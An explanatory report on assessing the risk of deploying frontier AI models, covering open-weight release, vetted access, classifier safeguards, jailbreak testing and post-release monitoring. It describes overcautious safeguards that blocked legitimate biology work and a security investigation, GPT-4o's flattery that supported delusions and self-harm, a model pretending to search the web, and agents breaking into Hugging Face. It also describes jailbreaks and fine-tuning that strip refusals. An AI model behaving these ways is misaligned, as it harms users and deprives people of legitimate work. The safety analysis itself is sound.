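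Shevlane and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that evaluations themselves could harm outsiders, and had recommended tight control over a risky model's network access and tools. They also wanted developers to re-evaluate a model before giving it new tools that could increase risk. AISI's experience suggests that developers should also reassess the risk when the model changes but its tools don't. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building controls to limit what each agent can reach. It is also adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the task, and checks to confirm that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

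## How does the depth of access change the risk?

The depth of access limits how much of the model a user can reach. It is separate from an agent's permissions, which limit what the model can reach in the outside world. Someone with a chat window can only send requests, while someone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A release decision depends just as much on what the developer can still see and whether it can revoke access.

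### The range of access

| Form of access | What the user can change | What the developer can see | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered chat product | Their own messages and a few settings | The conversations | Yes |
| API | Also the standing instructions, the tools and the software around the model | Requests and answers, but little of what the customer does with them | Yes |
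| Fine-tuning through an API | Also the model's behaviour, through further training | Also the training data | Yes, including the altered version |
| Relaxed safeguards for vetted users | Usually the same as with an API, but the model answers more requests | Also who the user is and what work they do | Yes, and the user can go back to the ordinary version |
| Open weights | Everything, including the safety training | Nothing, unless users choose to report it | No |

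The third column shows the most a developer can see, and contracts can limit what it sees. Under some business contracts, the developer stores none of the customer's data. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that automated checks still scan for misuse in this system, but that the customer is responsible for any human review by default.

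Fine-tuning is the first level of access that lets a customer change the model itself. An insurer might use it to teach a model the style of its claims letters, but further training can also remove safety behaviour. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing, and others who did the same to a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. Even harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A developer that offers fine-tuning therefore has to assess the altered models too, but it can at least inspect the training data, test the altered models and switch them off.

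After a developer withdraws access, users keep the answers they already have and can use them to train another model, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says that some groups do this on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and that they could then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. The developer can still stop an account's further use of the original model by closing the account, unless it has published the model's weights.

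### Why an open-weight release is a different decision

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. That same year, OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have removed the copies already in use.

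Suppose a flaw causes ten serious incidents a week, and the developer notices after eight weeks. If the developer hosts the model, it can stop the harm after about 80 incidents. If it has published the weights and half the users install a corrected version, the uncorrected copies cause another 260 incidents over the next year. People who were exploiting the flaw have no reason to install the corrected version.

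A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so one that is unsure about publishing them can keep the model on its own servers for a few more months while it gathers evidence. It can still publish the weights later, though waiting delays the benefits.

The assessment also has to cover versions of the model that don't exist yet. Filters on inputs and outputs offer very little protection because, as Casper and colleagues note, anyone running the model can trivially disable them. Refusals offer little more. The weights will still be in circulation when people have better fine-tuning methods and better tools to connect to the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that developers should set lower capability thresholds for taking action on an open release than on a closed one.

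A developer can try to build in protection that survives fine-tuning, most simply by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned a subject is harder to misuse than one that has learned to refuse questions about it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields has made some models durably less knowledgeable about biological threats, but that other attempts have failed. The approach may also be poorly suited to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Any safeguard can be undone with enough data and training, so developers can realistically aim only to increase the amount required.

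### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is little evidence of how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.

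OpenAI assessed whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained away nearly all of the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology with specialist data and a web browser, and in cybersecurity with 264 hacking exercises.

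They compared the results with three leading open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below High too.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

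The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches, which training on hacking did not fix. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), and the company released it.

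The fine-tuning was necessary because testing only the version meant for release would have missed the model's ability. On a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the human experts.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data was small and left out some skills, their agents had only basic tools, and they did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some results were too noisy to separate one model from another. The argument also depends on the rating of o3, because if OpenAI had underestimated o3, it would have underestimated gpt-oss as well.

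### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The reasoning is the same as for the exceptions in developers' frameworks for when rivals are less cautious: holding back a model prevents little harm if an equivalent one is already available. Wallace and colleagues relied more on this comparison than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model after publishing its weights.

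How much risk a published model adds depends on what it is compared with. A closed model might already give an attacker some help, but its developer can block requests and close accounts, so a published model with the same test score adds more risk than the score suggests. The gpt-oss study also left out differences in how easy models are to run and fine-tune. But the researchers fine-tuned only their own model, not rival open models, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added.

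Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a score of 60% on a biology test would be alarming, and the best open model scores 45%. If five developers in turn each release a model 3 points better than the last, each can truthfully say that its model adds little compared with the previous release, but the fifth model reaches 60%. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and said developers should also consider absolute risk.

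The comparison should also apply to benefits. A model that adds little risk because a similar one is already available may also add little benefit for researchers and businesses. Developers can fairly claim a large benefit and a small added risk only if the model is better at useful things than at dangerous ones, or has other advantages such as a lower price.

### How open-weight developers assessed their 2026 releases

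The gap between open and closed models has become small enough to make these decisions harder. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models were six months to a year behind. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and its overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. According to CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. CAISI finished this assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the model became available for anyone to download.

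Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, left time for outside tests before it published the weights of Kimi K3. It launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI evaluated the model together in this period (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, and Moonshot then released the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release for open models, but eleven days is very little time to learn from it.

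TechInformed also noted that the agencies had switched off the safeguards of the American closed models they used for comparison. The public versions of those models have their safeguards on, while anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can remove any safeguards it has. An open model that got the same score as a closed one in such a test would therefore be more useful to an ordinary attacker. Kimi K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, offers some protection for now. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers.

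These government tests show what the models could do, but not how the developers reached their decisions. Among leading open-weight developers, Z.ai has explained most clearly how it thinks it should assess a release, in the November 2026 framework it wrote with Concordia AI. That framework adopts the red and yellow lines from Concordia's earlier framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Under it, developers set the safety margin by considering the model's abilities, where people will run it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm.

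The framework leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. That is debatable, since nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that began to act dangerously. The framework also appeared five months after GLM-5.2, so whether Z.ai follows it will become clear only with later releases.

### The case for and against openness

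Much of the case for open weights concerns research. Some studies of how a model works internally need direct access to its weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims more thoroughly when the developer doesn't control their access. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and let speakers of a language that large companies neglect adapt a model themselves.

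Open models also create competition and make customers less dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them, because nobody can take away a model that an organisation has already downloaded. By contrast, organisations using Claude Mythos 5 lost access to it for a time in 2026 because of US export controls, according to the announcements on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

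Open-weight models have already been used to cause harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In 2024 a US government report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act if they became more capable. Toh and Jain, who cite that report, would allow open weights for less capable models but not for frontier ones.

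The two sides disagree much less about small models, where the worst misuse is limited, than about frontier models. Toh and Jain's proposal would preserve most of the benefits for education and local use, but it would hurt safety research, because a small model may lack the abilities that researchers most need to study. A developer could give selected researchers deep access without publishing the weights. But the developer would then choose who studies its model and could end their access, which weakens the independence that makes outside research valuable.

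The risk of cyberattacks depends heavily on whether defenders can use the time before open models catch up with closed ones. The Decoder reports that AISI sees this gap as a period in which defenders with the strongest closed models can prepare. A few months are enough to fix a flaw in a well-run cloud service, but may not be enough for a hospital or water company that rarely updates its software.

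### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use this period when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 April that the company gave the model to a group of technology and security firms to strengthen their defences. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

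By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security standards before getting access.

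Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company was still not offering the model to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. The company also expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, some possibly without such safeguards, so restricting access could only delay the risk of misuse.

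How well defenders used that time depends on how many flaws they fixed, not how many they found. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools, but its programme had reached only about 200. The rest benefited when a partner repaired software they also used, but they couldn't use the model to search their own software for flaws.

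Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos 5.2's abilities without letting every customer use the model directly. Its product Claude Security uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which requires much less trust in the customer than letting them give the model any instruction.

### Who gets fuller access

Security professionals who need the model itself can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The program has three tiers and covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as some less powerful Claude models.

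| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised test attacks and developing attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Also evidence of professional testing, staff background checks, control of devices and networks | Also authority to test such systems and a need that the tier below doesn't meet; the US government helps review |
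| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A security testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. An approved firm needs separate permission to use the model on behalf of clients, and the clients may not prompt it themselves. Mythos users must also normally let Anthropic keep the data for 30 days.

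These checks can establish who somebody is and whether they do security work, but not what they intend. Organisations also vouch for many of their own security controls, and a criminal could steal a vetted user's account. Anthropic reduces the risk of theft by requiring Defense Access users to replace their API keys (the codes that give software access to the model) at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys. OpenAI, which runs a similar scheme, concedes in *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, a Japanese version of its application form, that the extra checks will not prevent all misuse.

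Anthropic has worked with the US government to develop a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, and has enrolled the first participants. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for threats from its staff. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

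Both companies can withdraw access at any time, but in biology that may be too late, because a single answer can be enough to enable harm. The checks made before granting access therefore matter more.

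## What do moderation and use restrictions add?

Most people who use a frontier model never go through that kind of vetting. Developers instead rely on rules about what these users may do with the model and on moderation, which means checking requests and answers and acting on the results. Shevlane and colleagues included both in their list of deployment variables. A company can tighten either one quickly if it hosts the model, but it can't enforce them if it has published the weights.

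### The path of a request

The usage policy, the terms that every customer accepts, forbids uses such as asking a model to help break into a water company's network. A policy alone stops only people who intend to follow the rules, such as a business deciding which products to build. But it defines what the other safeguards must enforce and gives the developer grounds for closing an account.

In July 2026 Anthropic published the rules behind Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which sort requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include breaking into a system to show its owner that it is vulnerable, which is routine work for security testers. Low-risk dual uses are mainly defensive, and benign uses include debugging and studying the logs of an attack.

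For the two middle groups, the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. That depends on who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed, which only account checks can establish. But checks on ordinary accounts are limited. When US export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

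The next checks look at the content. An input classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks text, screens the request. The model may then refuse, as its developer trained it to. It can take the whole conversation into account, but it is also the system the attacker is trying to persuade. An output classifier screens the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, so it may catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent.

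All these content checks have to work within seconds, usually on one conversation. Later review can cover many days and several accounts, so it can reveal a project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. If the review confirms misuse, the developer can suspend the account. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 safeguards aim to make prohibited activity "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable".

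### Layers that fail together

Suppose that a model's trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 0.5% get through. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the model missed)

The last term is 5% only if the two layers fail independently. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 5% of harmful requests get through, ten times as many as with independent failures. Attackers push the share toward this higher figure because they search for requests that pass every layer.

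Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compare layered safeguards to a plane that can land safely after one engine fails. But contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and safeguards trained on similar examples can share a weakness in the same way. A second layer adds most when it works differently from the first. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found evidence of this at Anthropic when they combined an ordinary classifier, which reads text, with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The two appeared to pick up different signs of harm, so together they could give stronger protection than either alone. A developer has to test the layers together to find out how much stronger.

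### Anthropic's classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the harmful requests in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions. To train their classifiers, they start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. An AI model writes thousands of examples based on the list, and the classifiers learn from these. To cover a new threat, the developer changes the list and generates new examples.

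Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In what they estimated to be more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let participants receive some text after the classifier had flagged it.

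The early version also refused far more requests than later ones. A more practical version refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This version increased refusals on Anthropic's public chat service by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing to run the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the early version, so they are only indirect evidence about the practical one.

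Cunningham and colleagues later tested a design of this type, set to refuse few harmless requests, and testers bypassed it. They then built an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save money, they added a cheap first classifier that reads all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more expensive one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block the user. The table compares these versions. A bypass counts as serious if it worked on more than five of the eight test questions.

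| Version | Serious bypasses found | Worked on all eight questions | Computing cost, relative to the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4, after 27 hours on average | About two-thirds |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 in 569,000 | None in the paid testing programme | About one-fifth |

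Two bypasses are too few to show that the exchange classifier is twice as strong as the older design. The questions and rewards also changed before the two-stage test. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The final version added probes and used less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it without finding a jailbreak that drew highly detailed answers to all eight questions.

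Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. Two of the attacks on the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap suggests that an attacker who kept looking might find a bypass that reduced accuracy less.

### What outside testers found in 2026

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models. They assembled 1,000 at random from mostly public techniques and the other 500 with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, which covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon.

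| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds, because the testers found nothing to price.

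By contrast, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbreaks didn't appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

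The two findings on GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible. FAR.AI tested the model after launch, when OpenAI had already fixed the attacks it knew about, and did not use methods that adapt to the model's responses. Its test shows whether someone with a collection of known techniques can bypass the safeguards, while AISI's shows what a skilled team can do with time to experiment. A risk assessment needs both results because the two kinds of attacker differ in number and in how much damage they could do.

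Strong protection in one field is also weak evidence of strong protection in others. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes the improvements in safety to engineering investment. FAR.AI's results for Grok also show uneven protection across fields. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other field they found at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

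### From a block rate to a risk estimate

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per attempt, not per attacker, and an attacker who fails can try again. In the earlier example, safeguards that stopped 95% of 300 would-be attackers let 15 through. If the safeguards instead stopped 95% of attempts, and each attacker made 20 independent attempts, each would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and about 190 of the 300 would get through.

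Detection can limit the number of attempts. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads the developer to close the account. Each attempt ends in success, a ban or another try, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

s / (s + (1 − s)b)

The table applies this to the 300 attackers, with s set to 5% and invented values for b. Each attacker has one account and keeps trying until the developer closes the account or the attacker has enough answers.

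| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Attackers who get one harmful answer | Attackers who get ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 300 |
| 1% | 252 | 53 |
| 10% | 103 | Fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 29 | Fewer than 1 |

Bans therefore help most against projects that need many answers, such as a long cyberattack, and less where one answer is enough. Their effect also depends on account checks. With a 10% chance of a ban, an attacker who replaced each banned account would lose 19 accounts on average before collecting ten answers. Losing that many is a small nuisance if opening an account takes only an email address, but a serious obstacle if it takes proof of identity.

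The formula stops working once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, because almost every later attempt succeeds. The hard part is finding one. In Cunningham and colleagues' test of the older design, participants sent about 53,000 queries for each serious bypass they found. On a live service, the developer would have a good chance of noticing that many suspicious requests, but in a test it wants the participants to keep going. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and enforcement for AISI in 2025 so that AISI could examine parts of the system separately. Such tests can exaggerate how easily an ordinary attacker would succeed.

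They can also understate the danger from a determined attacker, who may have months instead of hours, use stolen accounts or learn from other people's jailbreaks. If attackers switch to a less protected model, the safeguards prevent less harm than the block rate suggests.

Developers can't simply ban everyone whose request sets off a classifier. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and flags 0.05% of all traffic would produce 50,000 flags a day. Only 950 would be correct, so more than 98% would be false alarms. To find attackers, the developer has to look for patterns across many requests.

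An assessor also has to judge how much a known jailbreak matters. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government imposed its export controls after learning of this. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand a new technique.

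Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, so the score for the same model behaviour can fall as other models gain the same capabilities, even if nobody fixes the jailbreak.

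### Blocked legitimate work

Anthropic gave the classifiers for Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, a wide safety margin. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report flagged ordinary coding and debugging even more often.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries redirected to a less capable model. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. An August update reduced these redirects by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

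How much the safeguards hinder users depends on their work. A novelist might never notice them, but a virologist would find Claude Fable 5 almost unusable. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* gives Anthropic's launch estimate of how often the safeguards triggered. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test.

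Blocking defenders can increase risk. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents and tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

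Anthropic's published rules class log analysis and incident response as benign, so Fable should not have blocked this work. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but advised defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. Vetted access could solve the same problem, but only for organisations that apply in advance, because even Anthropic's two-day target for approving defenders would be too slow during a break-in.

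### Privacy and unmonitored customers

To find patterns across requests, a developer has to keep data that many businesses don't want it to have. Hospitals, banks and law firms often use AI under zero data retention, an agreement that the developer won't store their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safeguards for such customers check each interaction separately. These checks can still block an obviously dangerous request, but may miss a harmful project spread over a week of requests. Developers can keep some information without storing the text. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements to enforce its usage policy.

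When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring these customers to let it store their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records every access. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule hard to accept.

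Both companies then looked for ways to detect patterns without reading customers' data. Anthropic's customer-held storage system sends warnings to the customer's own staff. This works well against someone who has stolen an employee's login, since the customer also wants to catch the thief. It is weaker if the people receiving the warnings are responsible for the misuse. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI the type and severity of a suspected problem but not the conversation. OpenAI can act against a customer, but it has less evidence to tell a real attack from a false alarm unless the customer agrees to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

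Anthropic also exempted eligible organisations from data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until its own system was ready, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. These organisations are probably among its less risky customers, but criminals can steal their accounts too, and Anthropic says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring. A risk assessment should therefore treat these customers as a separate deployment with a lower chance of detection.

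## What has to be checked after release?

Monitoring how people use a model helps developers catch attackers and check whether their judgement before release was right. Shevlane and colleagues gave two reasons why evaluation often has to continue after release. First, nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave among real users, who find new applications and new ways of prompting it, or among other AI agents that react to what it does. Second, developers change their models, for example by training them further on usage data or connecting them to more tools.

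One proposed ideal is "continuous deployment review", in which the developer keeps reassessing a deployment through tests and monitoring, and can adjust or end it at any time. If a deployment proved unsafe in a way the developer could have recognised, an outside auditor could examine why the developer approved it. The developer would also use what it learned when deciding whether to train later models.

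In practice, staff watch how the model behaves in use. When they notice a problem that nobody had tested for, they write a test for it and run that test on later versions. The developer's tests then cover problems found in use as well as those it anticipated. But users meet each new problem before the test for it exists, so the harm depends on how fast the developer notices and reacts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

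An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

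The tests before release generally looked good. OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of people using the existing version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

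The trial with users agreed with the new training signal, but it was weaker evidence than it appeared, because both measured much the same thing and would miss the same problems. A model trained partly to please users will probably do well in a test of whether users are pleased.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Widespread reports soon followed that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid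 new faults.

The episode lasted about five days. The correction was quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault was also unusually easy to notice, because it appeared in ordinary conversations and was often absurd. Users might never have complained about milder flattery.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The spec's section on sycophancy rules out flattery, but OpenAI had no release test that checked for it.

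OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to decide on launches. The company also said it would block launches on testers' judgement even when the measurements looked good, let volunteers try some models early, and describe the known limitations of smaller updates. Giving more weight to testers' judgement addresses the mistake directly, but OpenAI did not say how much concern from testers would stop a launch.

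### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can also look for such problems before release by replaying old conversations through the new model, as OpenAI does in the deployment simulations described earlier. Williams and colleagues use automated graders to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and they also run an audit that searches the replayed conversations for kinds that nobody has named yet.

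They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which it relied on for launch decisions, uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the kinds of forbidden content that both covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing test 54%, which is little better than chance. Difficult prompts seem to be a poor guide to whether ordinary users will see more or less misbehaviour, though they can still show how a model behaves under pressure.

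The simulation was less reliable at predicting exact rates. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was underestimating how often the model would pretend to search the web, as mentioned earlier. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. They found that these differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

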